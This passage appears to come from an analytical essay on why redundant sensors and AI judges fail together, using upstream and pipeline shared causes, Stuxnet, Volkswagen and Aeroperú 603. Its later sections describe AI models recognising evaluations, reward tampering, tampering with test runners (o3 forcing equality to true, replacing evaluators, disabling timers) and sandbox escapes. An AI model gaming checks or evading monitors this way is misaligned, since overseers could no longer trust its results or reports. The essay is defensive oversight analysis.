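The usual advice is to choose judges from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps by comparing how more than 350 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

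Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Engineers look for coupling factors like these in a plant, and some were just as hard to see from outside. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

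More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging, but they also note that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the truth. Good models may get only the hard questions wrong, and may then choose the same plausible wrong answer. In either case, an owner who replaces weak judges with strong ones will see fewer errors, but the remaining errors will be more alike.

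Choosing judges from different companies is a weak guarantee of independence. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each joined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation.

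Shared errors also affect a single judge when it grades another model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

The effective number of votes uses only the correlations between pairs of sensors. But the danger in a panel is that all its members fail at once, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often this happens. Chen writes β for the rate at which every model is wrong on the same question, but *co-failure rate* is clearer here because β already stands for the engineers' fraction of shared failures.

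The proof uses three sensors and two possible patterns of error:

| Sensors wrong on a case | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 of cases | never |
| Exactly one | never | 3/4 of cases |
| Exactly two | 3/4 of cases | never |
| All three | never | 1/4 of cases |

Within each row, every combination of wrong sensors is equally likely. In both patterns, each sensor is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. The correlation between any two sensors is zero, so the formula gives three effective votes in both cases. But the co-failure rate is zero in pattern A and 1/4 in pattern B, while under full independence it would be 1/8.

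The same thing happens with more reliable sensors. If three sensors are each wrong 1 time in 10 and every pair is uncorrelated, the co-failure rate for all three can still be anything from zero to 1 in 100. Full independence would make it 1 in 1,000. An owner who found no correlation in any pair and assumed full independence could therefore underestimate the co-failure rate by a factor of ten.

Chen explains large co-failure rates with a *common-shock* model. With probability π, a question is so hard that every model fails. On all other questions each model fails independently with probability α₀, so the co-failure rate of *m* models is

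π + (1 − π)α₀<sup>*m*</sup>.

This has the same form as the beta-factor model, with the hard questions as the shared cause. With π at 5% and α₀ at 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten on almost exactly 5%, and adding more barely changes the rate. In the hidden-score model, the co-failure rate keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows, provided the latent correlation is below 1. The two statistical models can therefore give the same co-failure rate for every pair but very different rates for a large pool.

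Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A hidden-score model predicted 2.1% when fitted to the average latent correlation and 2.3% when fitted to every pair separately. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

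Estimating this excess correctly depends on using the right correlation. The ordinary correlation between the models' right and wrong marks was 0.53, while the latent correlation was 0.78. Using the ordinary correlation in the hidden-score model would make the excess look 32-fold, which Chen calls an artefact of the calculation.

A faulty answer key or grading program would also make every model fail at once, so some of the 17 failures may be grading errors. Chen guarded against this in a second test, on programming problems, by keeping only those where a known correct solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, about three times as many as predicted. With so few shared failures, that ratio is again uncertain (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2).

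The co-failure rate also depended on the form of the question. At least one model got each of 130 multiple-choice science questions right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions, asked 18 models to answer in their own words, and had a panel of AI judges mark the answers. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79. When there are only a few options, some model in a large pool is likely to pick the right one by luck, so a multiple-choice test can hide a gap in what the models know.

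Pairwise correlations are more useful for small panels. In Chen's mathematics data, the hidden-score model was accurate for pairs, but its underestimate grew steadily as the pool expanded to 67. Li and Hai used about half of their cases to fit a version with a separate correlation for every pair. They then predicted how committees of three to nine judges would perform on the remaining cases under every *k*-out-of-*n* voting rule, weighing false approvals against false rejections. The model explained 96.7% of the variation in the results, against 84.0% for a model that assumed independence. An owner with five judges can therefore learn a good deal from their pairwise correlations, but an owner who relies on a large pool never failing together has to count how often the whole pool fails.

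Even in a small panel, a single measure of independence can improve while the panel's decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues constructed a test in which a group of judges with a shared bias led the majority to the wrong answer on up to 20% of cases. As they increased the share of these cases, the panel's decisions got worse, but the correlation averaged over all the judges fell and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

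### Correlations measured without selection

None of these studies optimised anything against the judges. Kohli's sentence pairs and Chen's mathematics problems came from existing collections, and the answers that Kim and colleagues compared were ordinary attempts at a test. Like an engineer's β, the correlations and co-failure rates describe ordinary cases. They don't show what would happen if a system were trained on the judges' approval, as systems are in experiments with ensembles of reward models (learned judges whose scores serve as the training signal).

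In about half of the pairs that all nine judges got wrong in Kohli's study, the panel leaned towards "contradiction" where most people had chosen another label. A system that gains from a verdict of "contradiction" could learn to write sentences that trigger this shared bias.

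## A shared cause upstream of all the sensors

A plugged pressure tap disables every sensor attached to it, and misleading evidence can lead a whole jury to the wrong verdict. Whoever controls the shared input controls all the readings or votes that depend on it, without tampering with individual sensors or jurors.

### The causal graph

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the graph for a shared upstream channel, the ground truth *Y* affects an intermediate variable *X*, and *X* affects the sensors, *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>k</sub>:

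*Y* → *X* → *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>, …, *S*<sub>k</sub>

Suppose five cameras watch a diamond in a display case. *Y* is whether the diamond is there, and *X* is the light that reaches the cameras from the case. The cameras may differ in make, age and resolution, but they all respond to the light rather than to the diamond itself.

Information theory puts a limit on what such sensors can reveal. The *mutual information* between two variables, written I(*A*; *B*), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. It is zero if the variables are unrelated. The *data-processing inequality* states that

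I(*Y*; *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>k</sub>) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*).

The proof is short. Let *S* stand for all the readings together. There are two ways to split up the information that *X* and *S* jointly carry about *Y*:

I(*Y*; *X*, *S*) = I(*Y*; *X*) + I(*Y*; *S* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *S*) + I(*Y*; *X* | *S*).

The term I(*Y*; *S* | *X*) is the information the readings add about *Y* for someone who already knows *X*. It is zero because *Y* affects the sensors only through *X*. Since I(*Y*; *X* | *S*) cannot be negative, I(*Y*; *S*) is at most I(*Y*; *X*), however many sensors there are.

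For example, suppose the outcome occurs half the time and *X* matches it in 90% of cases. *X* then carries 0.53 bits of information about the outcome, out of a possible 1. If each sensor independently reads *X* correctly 90% of the time, one sensor matches the outcome in 82% of cases, a majority vote of three in 87.8% and a majority vote of nine in 89.9%. Adding more sensors cannot raise the match rate above 90%.

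That limit applies while *X* still responds to the outcome. Suppose someone fixes *X* at the value that normally indicates success, for instance by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the display case. This removes the arrow from *Y* to *X*, because the diamond no longer affects the light that reaches the cameras. *X* is now constant and carries no information about *Y*, so by the same inequality the readings carry none either. All the sensors become uninformative at once, however accurate they are and however much they differ.

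More accurate sensors make the deception more convincing. If the diamond is gone and the photograph is in place, five sensors that each read *X* correctly 90% of the time will all report success in 59% of cases. If each is correct 99% of the time, this rises to 95%, leaving fewer stray disagreements that might have made the owner look inside.

### Counting separate paths

Most real arrangements have several intermediate variables, and the owner needs to know how many of them a tamperer would have to control. The owner can find out by adding the final verdict to the graph and looking for the *minimum vertex cut*, which is the smallest set of variables that includes at least one on every path from the ground truth to the verdict. The set may include sensors and intermediate variables, but not the ground truth or the verdict.

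*Menger's theorem*, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives another way to find the size of this cut. If no arrow runs directly from the ground truth to the verdict, the size equals the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate variables. The table applies this to four ways of guarding a diamond with five sensors.

| Five sensors | What lies between the diamond and the sensors | Separate paths |
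|---|---|---|
| Five cameras | light from the case, which reaches all five | 1 |
| Three cameras and two scales | light for the cameras, weight for the scales | 2 |
| Three cameras, a scale and a heat probe | light, weight and heat conduction | 3 |
| Five sensors that each respond to a different property | five different properties | 5 |

A tamperer could interfere with five cameras one by one, but changing the light would affect them all in a single intervention. Because all five paths pass through the light, the owner has five sensors but only one separate path. Adding a sixth camera would leave the number of separate paths at one, whereas replacing one of the cameras with a scale would raise it to two.

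The count applies when the owner accepts a result only if every sensor reports success. Under a majority vote, a tamperer who controls the light in the third arrangement has three of the five votes and can ignore the scale and the probe.

The count also treats all the variables as equally easy to control. Two paths that are easy to control may protect the diamond less well than one that is hard to control. An owner who can estimate how hard each variable is to control should therefore look for the cut with the lowest total difficulty instead of the one with the fewest variables.

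Finally, the count of separate paths will be too high if the owner's graph omits a variable that several sensors share, such as the lighting circuit or a recorder that stores every reading.

### Aeroperú flight 603

On 2 October 1996, Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima at night and crashed into the Pacific, killing all 70 people on board. An airliner senses outside air pressure through *static ports*, small openings in the fuselage. Lopez explained in a news report for FlightGlobal that these ports supply the altimeters, the airspeed indicators and the air-data computers. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, masking tape covered the three ports on the left side. Maintenance staff had put it there before washing and polishing the aircraft, and nobody removed it.

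The crew noticed during take-off that the altimeters were not responding, according to the official report by DGTA, Peru's air transport authority. The aircraft later struck the water at 260 knots, while the captain's instruments showed 450 knots and a height of 9,500 feet. All of these instruments were working, but the pressure they measured no longer corresponded to the aircraft's height.

The crew also asked air traffic control for their altitude. The controller's screen showed the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, which took it from the same pressure readings as the altimeter. The controller's answer therefore agreed with the altimeter and seemed to confirm it independently.

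One instrument, the radar altimeter, had a separate path. It measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below, so tape over the static ports does not affect it. It correctly triggered warnings that the aircraft was too low, but by then the crew had received so many false and contradictory alarms that they did not act on the true one. A sensor with a separate path protects the owner only if the final verdict gives that sensor's reading enough weight.

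The accident also shows how detailed an engineer's graph has to be. It must separate the pressure inside the ports, which a few strips of tape could alter, from the pressure of the atmosphere at a given height, which nobody can change. A single variable called "air pressure" would look safe. Afterwards, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended conspicuous warning flags on the covers that protect static ports during maintenance, which protected the shared variable without requiring another instrument.

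### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. Designers have treated this as a defence against deception, assuming that nobody can fool both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Earlier attacks had each worked on only one kind of sensor. Stickers and paint change what a camera sees but hardly affect lidar, and researchers had used lasers to deceive lidar but not camera-based detection.

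An object's shape affects both sensors. Cao and colleagues used a computer search to shape ordinary-looking roadside objects, such as a slightly worn traffic cone, so that the car's software would fail to detect them. Here, the sensors' false report of success is that the road is clear.

The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time against the software of two open-source driving systems in digital tests on 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three object types. The researchers also printed an object and recorded it with a real lidar on a vehicle, and the software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the object escaped detection by both at 85% to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

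In these results, the attacker had the advantage of knowing exactly how the car's software worked. The success rate fell to about 75% against software that the search had not targeted. The collisions took place only in simulation, and the software dates from 2021 or earlier. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, lists attacks on combined sensors as an emerging threat.

Most odd shapes would not have fooled either sensor, so the search had to find one that exploited weaknesses in both detection programs. The experiment therefore combines a shared upstream channel with errors that a search selected. The shared channel made the search much easier because the attacker had only one thing to adjust. Attacking the camera with stickers and the lidar with lasers would have required precise timing between the two attacks.

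### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the two examples so far, the instruments or the software gave wrong readings, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests with accurate readings. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted nearly half a million cars in the United States with a *defeat device*, software that detected official tests. During such a test, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The software checked for this using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

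When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The regulator wanted to know whether the cars were clean in ordinary driving, and it used emissions on the laboratory rollers as the intermediate variable. In a car without a defeat device, the same controls determine emissions on the rollers and on the road. The device let Volkswagen set the emissions on the rollers without changing those on the road. Additional gas analysers in the laboratory would all have correctly measured low emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable equipment to measure emissions on the road, where the software ran the car in its other mode.

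### AI models that recognise evaluations

An AI model can behave like these cars even if nobody has written a defeat device for it. Before releasing a model, developers run many tests of its honesty, resistance to misuse and other conduct to learn how it will behave in real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests, all its scores improve together. Researchers call the ability to make this distinction *evaluation awareness*.

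Models can often tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

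Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure what the models can recognise when prompted, not how often they think about it unprompted. Some of the apparent skill may depend on style. In real-use transcripts, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed, although it should have made no difference.

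A model's awareness of being tested can be a shared cause of sensor failure only if it changes the model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) describes the most direct evidence that it does. Researchers at Anthropic, the model's developer, suppressed internal patterns that they had linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for some of its improved scores but not all of them.

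Results for later models are mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which compliance with requests differed by more than 1% in only five when the models seemed to be under observation. It also cites 2026 work in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little effect on their behaviour.

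However, a model's words are an incomplete guide to whether it thinks it is being evaluated. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that if models act on awareness they never express, people who monitor only their outputs will systematically miss it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model, which behaved well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced descriptions such as "reward-model scoring example".

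The same analysis found cases where the model internally treated a situation as a fake test and took an unauthorised action anyway. Test awareness therefore does not determine this model's behaviour the way Volkswagen's software determined a car's emissions. The analysis cannot show how common either pattern is, because it used an early version of the model and mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

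### What more tests add

The automated audit in the same system card used about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The judge bases all of a session's scores on the same transcript, so they are not independent. If the audited model behaved well because it recognised a test, all the scores for that session reflect it.

Separate scenarios can help, since a model may recognise some and miss others. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in every test it fails to recognise. If its chances of recognising 20 tests are independent, the probability that it misbehaves in at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%. If the 20 tests are instead variations on three basic scenarios, and the model recognises either all the variations on a scenario or none, the probability is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%.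 With one basic scenario, it is 20%.

Anthropic met this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the company chose not to publish full results from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model had often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic expected that it had recognised the rest without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator similarly declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

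A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also behave well in real use that looks like a test. Tests built from realistic work are therefore more useful than additional tests that are obviously artificial, because a model that mistakes a realistic test for real work will show how it behaves in real work.

### Two kinds of sensor and one decoy

The definition is harder to apply when sensors measure different properties of the same object. For example, a camera and a scale monitor a diamond on a plate, and a thief replaces the diamond with a decoy that fools both. The sensors still don't share a channel, because the camera responds to appearance and the scale to weight, which are separate paths in the graph.

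The decoys available to the thief determine whether the paths are separate in practice. Cubic zirconia, a common imitation, looks like diamond but weighs over one and a half times as much for the same size, so a thief who uses it gets past the camera but still needs a way to get past the scale.

Moissanite, another imitation, is more troublesome. It resembles diamond, is only slightly lighter, and conducts heat so well that it passes many of the heat probes that jewellers use to reject cubic zirconia. A thief who chooses moissanite for its looks may therefore also fool the probe. The choice of material is a shared upstream cause that affects both the camera and the probe, even though they work on different physical principles.

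We can understand the traffic cone in Cao and colleagues' experiment in the same way. Camera and lidar are different instruments, but both depend on the obstacle's shape, which an attacker can change without removing the obstacle. An owner who wants to add a sensor should therefore ask what change to an available decoy would fool it, and whether fooling the other sensors already required that change.

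### Why the ground truth itself is not the problem

The definition may seem too broad. Every useful sensor responds to the ground truth, so any set of good sensors shares at least one upstream cause. If a shared cause were enough to make redundancy fail, redundancy could never work.

A shared cause is dangerous only when someone can set it without changing the ground truth. A thief who makes the cameras show a diamond by leaving the diamond in the case has done no harm. The photograph is dangerous because it produces the same readings whether or not the diamond is there. The minimum vertex cut excludes the ground truth for the same reason.

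It can be difficult to distinguish the ground truth from the channel that the sensors share. Roger and colleagues created a dataset of stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target and an auditor then checks the company's money by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In one story, the system plans to forge the website and fabricate the transaction records, but it would need a separate deception to defeat a call to the real bank.

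Suppose instead that the system alters the bank's own ledger, satisfying all three checks with one change. If the bank honours the new balance, the company can spend the money. The ground truth in this dataset is whether the account contains enough money by the deadline, so the system has succeeded, even though the ledger looks like a shared upstream channel. An owner who objects to the fraud has to define the outcome to require that the money was earned honestly, and then needs a check that does not depend on the balance.

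## A common pipeline through which all readings pass

Calling a bank a second time won't help an auditor if someone has altered the bank's ledger, because the bank will report the same false balance. But if the ledger is right and someone has rewritten the auditor's notes, a second call will expose the fraud. In that case the original check worked, and the error entered before the result reached the person relying on it.

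The auditor's notes are a common observation pipeline, through which every reading passes on its way to the owner. In the causal graph, the shared variable now comes after the sensors:

*Y* → *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>, …, *S*<sub>k</sub> → *P* → verdict

*Y* is again the ground truth, and *P* is what the pipeline delivers. The sensors may all be correct, but the owner sees only *P*. Holding *P* at a fixed value leaves the owner as uninformed as doing the same to an upstream variable would.

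Pipeline tampering and upstream tampering leave different evidence. If someone puts a photograph of a diamond in front of five cameras, each camera's memory card holds a picture of a diamond. If someone tampers with the guard room monitor instead, the cards hold pictures of an empty case. An owner who suspects the pipeline can therefore read a sensor directly or keep a raw record at each one. Neither step helps against upstream tampering, because the sensors received false input.

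### Why duplication usually stops at this stage

Several sensors usually serve one decision, so their readings have to come together somewhere. A plant's gauges often feed into one control room, one program runs all of a software project's tests, and one spreadsheet averages the scores from a company's five raters. Designers tend to think of these shared stages as infrastructure and leave them off the list of sensors, as the vault's owner did with the `print` function, so nobody asks how many there are.

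Even when failures are accidental, the stage that all readings share soon accounts for most of the risk. Three independent sensors that each miss a danger 1 time in 1,000 produce a wrong majority about 3 times in a million. If the display that shows the result fails 1 time in 10,000, the total failure rate rises to about 103 in a million, and the display causes 97% of the failures. A fourth sensor would make almost no difference, and neither would a second screen that takes its values from the same computer.

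Engineers usually make the shared stage simple and reliable, which works well against accidents. But a component that rarely breaks may still be easy to change on purpose. Someone who wants false readings gains more from changing this stage than from changing any one sensor.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an extreme version of this problem. They consider an agent, a program that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. Between the agent and everything it observes they place a *delusion box*. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a program *d* for the box to run. If the world produces the observation *o*<sup>e</sup>, the agent receives

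*o* = *d*(*o*<sup>e</sup>).

At first, *d* passes the observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. Since *d* acts on the whole observation, it doesn't matter whether that observation contains one reading or a thousand.

Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. A *reinforcement-learning* agent tries to maximise a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that it receives as part of its observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1.

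The agent does not know at the start whether the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, in the agent's estimation, and let *r* be the average reward that the agent expects without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*. Ignoring it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

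*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If ordinary work earns an average reward *r* of 0.5, the agent switches once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If *r* is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Earning more from ordinary work therefore delays the switch, but enough evidence will still cause it whenever *r* is below 1.

Two of the other agents also use the box. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent makes its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it tries to learn as much as possible about its environment and learns nothing about it from output it programmed itself.

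These agents are mathematical ideals, and Ring and Orseau offer arguments about them, not experiments. The arguments show what such an agent gains from controlling its observations once it has found a way to, but not how easily a real system would find one.

The box can also represent either kind of shared cause, depending on where the sensors are. In Ring and Orseau's diagram, the box is in front of the agent's sensors, so it is an upstream channel. If the sensors are part of the world behind the box, like gauges in a factory, the box is a pipeline.

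### Tampering with a reward or with its inputs

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* is the rule that turns information about the world into the agent's score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with this rule from tampering with the information it receives. The paper calls the second *reward-input tampering* and identifies it with the delusion box problem. In one of its examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

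They also build a small grid world in which an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. The reward function's input covers only four squares near the agent. By visiting a particular tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to this input, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most points by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

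Their distinction does not coincide with the one between an upstream cause and a pipeline:

| What the agent changes | Are the sensors' own readings right? | Type of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, for instance with a picture in front of the camera | no | reward input |
| The signal between the sensors and the reward function | yes | reward input |
| The reward function or its output | yes | reward function |

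The last two rows are both pipeline cases, but they call for different remedies. A reward function that takes the agent's full history of actions as input could in principle give no reward after the agent falsifies a signal. Everitt and colleagues point out that this fails once the agent has replaced the reward function, because the original no longer determines the reward.

Another remedy for false inputs is to reward the agent based on its beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped pictures to its own lens may still know that they are pictures. This is close to the idea behind latent knowledge and has the same difficulty, because the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

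Falsifying inputs sometimes handicaps the agent. If the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, covering the lens with fake diamonds also hides things it needs to see. Everitt and colleagues note that this problem disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate observations, since the agent can then falsify the reward function's observations and keep its own accurate.

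### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used separate observations in this way. The plant enriched uranium gas in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades. High gas pressure strains the centrifuges' rotors, so a protection system measured the pressure and opened valves to release excess gas. Langner (2013) analysed Stuxnet's code and the plant's design in *To Kill a Centrifuge*.

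An early version infected the industrial controllers that ran the protection system, each of which could serve up to 984 centrifuges. It sat between the electrical signals from the sensors and the plant's own control program, and usually passed the signals on unchanged. When certain conditions occurred in the plant, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended.

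The control program, the software alarms and the operators' screens all took their readings from the same controller, so the looped values reached all three and none was a separate safeguard. Meanwhile, the malicious code closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges and could not escape.

The loop alone would not have been enough, because each stage of a cascade also had its own pressure controller, which could open a valve without the main control program. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated these controllers through their data link to the main controller, so that they read any pressure as normal. Further sensors on the pipes into and out of the cascade would still have raised an alarm, but they used the same products and logic, so the attackers could defeat them in the same way with some extra work.

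While the operators saw a recording, the malicious code kept monitoring the real condition of the centrifuges. Langner thinks the attackers used this information to stop before causing a sudden mass failure, which would have helped Iranian engineers discover the cause.

Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed, which came in a later version, suspended the plant's control program for up to an hour. Langner points out that this attack did not replay readings, although many accounts say it did. Any screen that displayed rotor speed would have taken it from the controller's memory, where the last normal value remained because nothing was updating it. Since the rotors normally turn at a constant 63,000 revolutions per minute, the frozen value would have looked right even as the real speed rose to 84,600 or, in a later run, fell almost to zero.

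Staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound was only a crude indication of speed, but it did not pass through the controller.

The extent of the damage is unclear, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the plant's centrifuges were unreliable anyway. But the code shows that an attacker who controls a single point in a pipeline can defeat many working sensors. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant, since even a small change to its configuration could have made the pressure attack fail.

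### Software tests and the program that runs them

An AI coding system often has far easier access to its pipeline than Stuxnet's creators had to theirs. A *test runner* is a program that loads the code under test, runs each test and reports which ones passed. Often the code and the runner share one running process, so the code can alter objects that the runner uses. It may even be able to end the process before any test has run, with the exit code 0, which many automated systems treat as success.

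When a hundred tests report through the same runner, they can count as one sensor. Suppose a faulty program has a 90% chance of passing any single test, independently of the others. It will pass all 100 only about 1 time in 38,000. But if 1 faulty program in 200 also alters the runner so that it reports every test as passed, then at least 1 in 200 will appear to pass everything, however many tests are added.

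In an early example from 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that a language model had edited both its own reward and the check on that edit. The check added little protection because the model could access it too.

By 2025, models were doing similar things in ordinary capability tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, a scoring program was supposed to compare o3's result with the correct answer, but o3 returned an object with an equality operator modified to make every comparison true. Adding test inputs would not have helped, because each comparison would have used the same operator. In another task, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its programs with one that always reported success.

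A third task measured both correctness and speed. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in the running program and returned it. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timer relied on, so the solution appeared both correct and almost infinitely fast. Correctness and speed normally trade off against each other, but measuring both gave no protection because one submission could interfere with how each was measured.

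METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one task. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function. The figures include copied answers as well as altered scoring code, and METR warns that it may have missed cases.

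Telling the model not to cheat had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs for each wording. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use methods the designer probably intended. When METR showed o3 one of its plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

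False passes during training can also change how a system behaves elsewhere. Rogero summarises a November 2025 paper from Anthropic in which a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. If an owner adds a monitor after such training, the system may therefore be more likely to interfere with it.

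Newer models often have lower rates, though the definitions differ. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Cheating here meant obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task, so these rates exclude tampering with the runner. A classifier flagged attempts much more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on a set of environments that recent models shared.

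The same document describes tasks in which models operate a complete computer through its screen. On new tasks of this type, Mythos 5.1 reward hacked about 15% of the time. The hacks Anthropic had seen in training included searching for answer files and tampering with the container, the isolated software environment where the task ran.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. The gap between developers suggests that effort can reduce the problem. But even at a rate well below 1%, a system that makes thousands of attempts in training can find a successful hack, and the reward then makes it more likely to repeat that hack.

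### Isolating the runner

A developer may reply that this is a fault in the test set-up, and that the runner should be put out of reach. The code under test can run on one machine and send its answers as plain data to a second machine, which holds the correct answers, compares the two sets and records the result. The modified equality operator would then have no effect, because the comparison would happen on a machine where o3's code never runs.

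This is good advice, and Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit environments reduce reward hacking. But isolation is difficult to complete, because a runner has to accept some input from the system it tests, and ordinary input can carry an exploit. Rogero reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Everitt and colleagues mention an older example from video games, a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by performing a particular sequence of moves.

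Developers can also misjudge whether an environment is secure. Anthropic audited its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. The company had tested them against older models that could not find some of the hacks, and it had not rechecked the older environments after improving its procedures. Blocking one route often left another open. For instance, a model without terminal access might run code through the browser's console.

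Some newer models look for such routes less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, or isolated environment. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios were impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so its behaviour in real use may differ.

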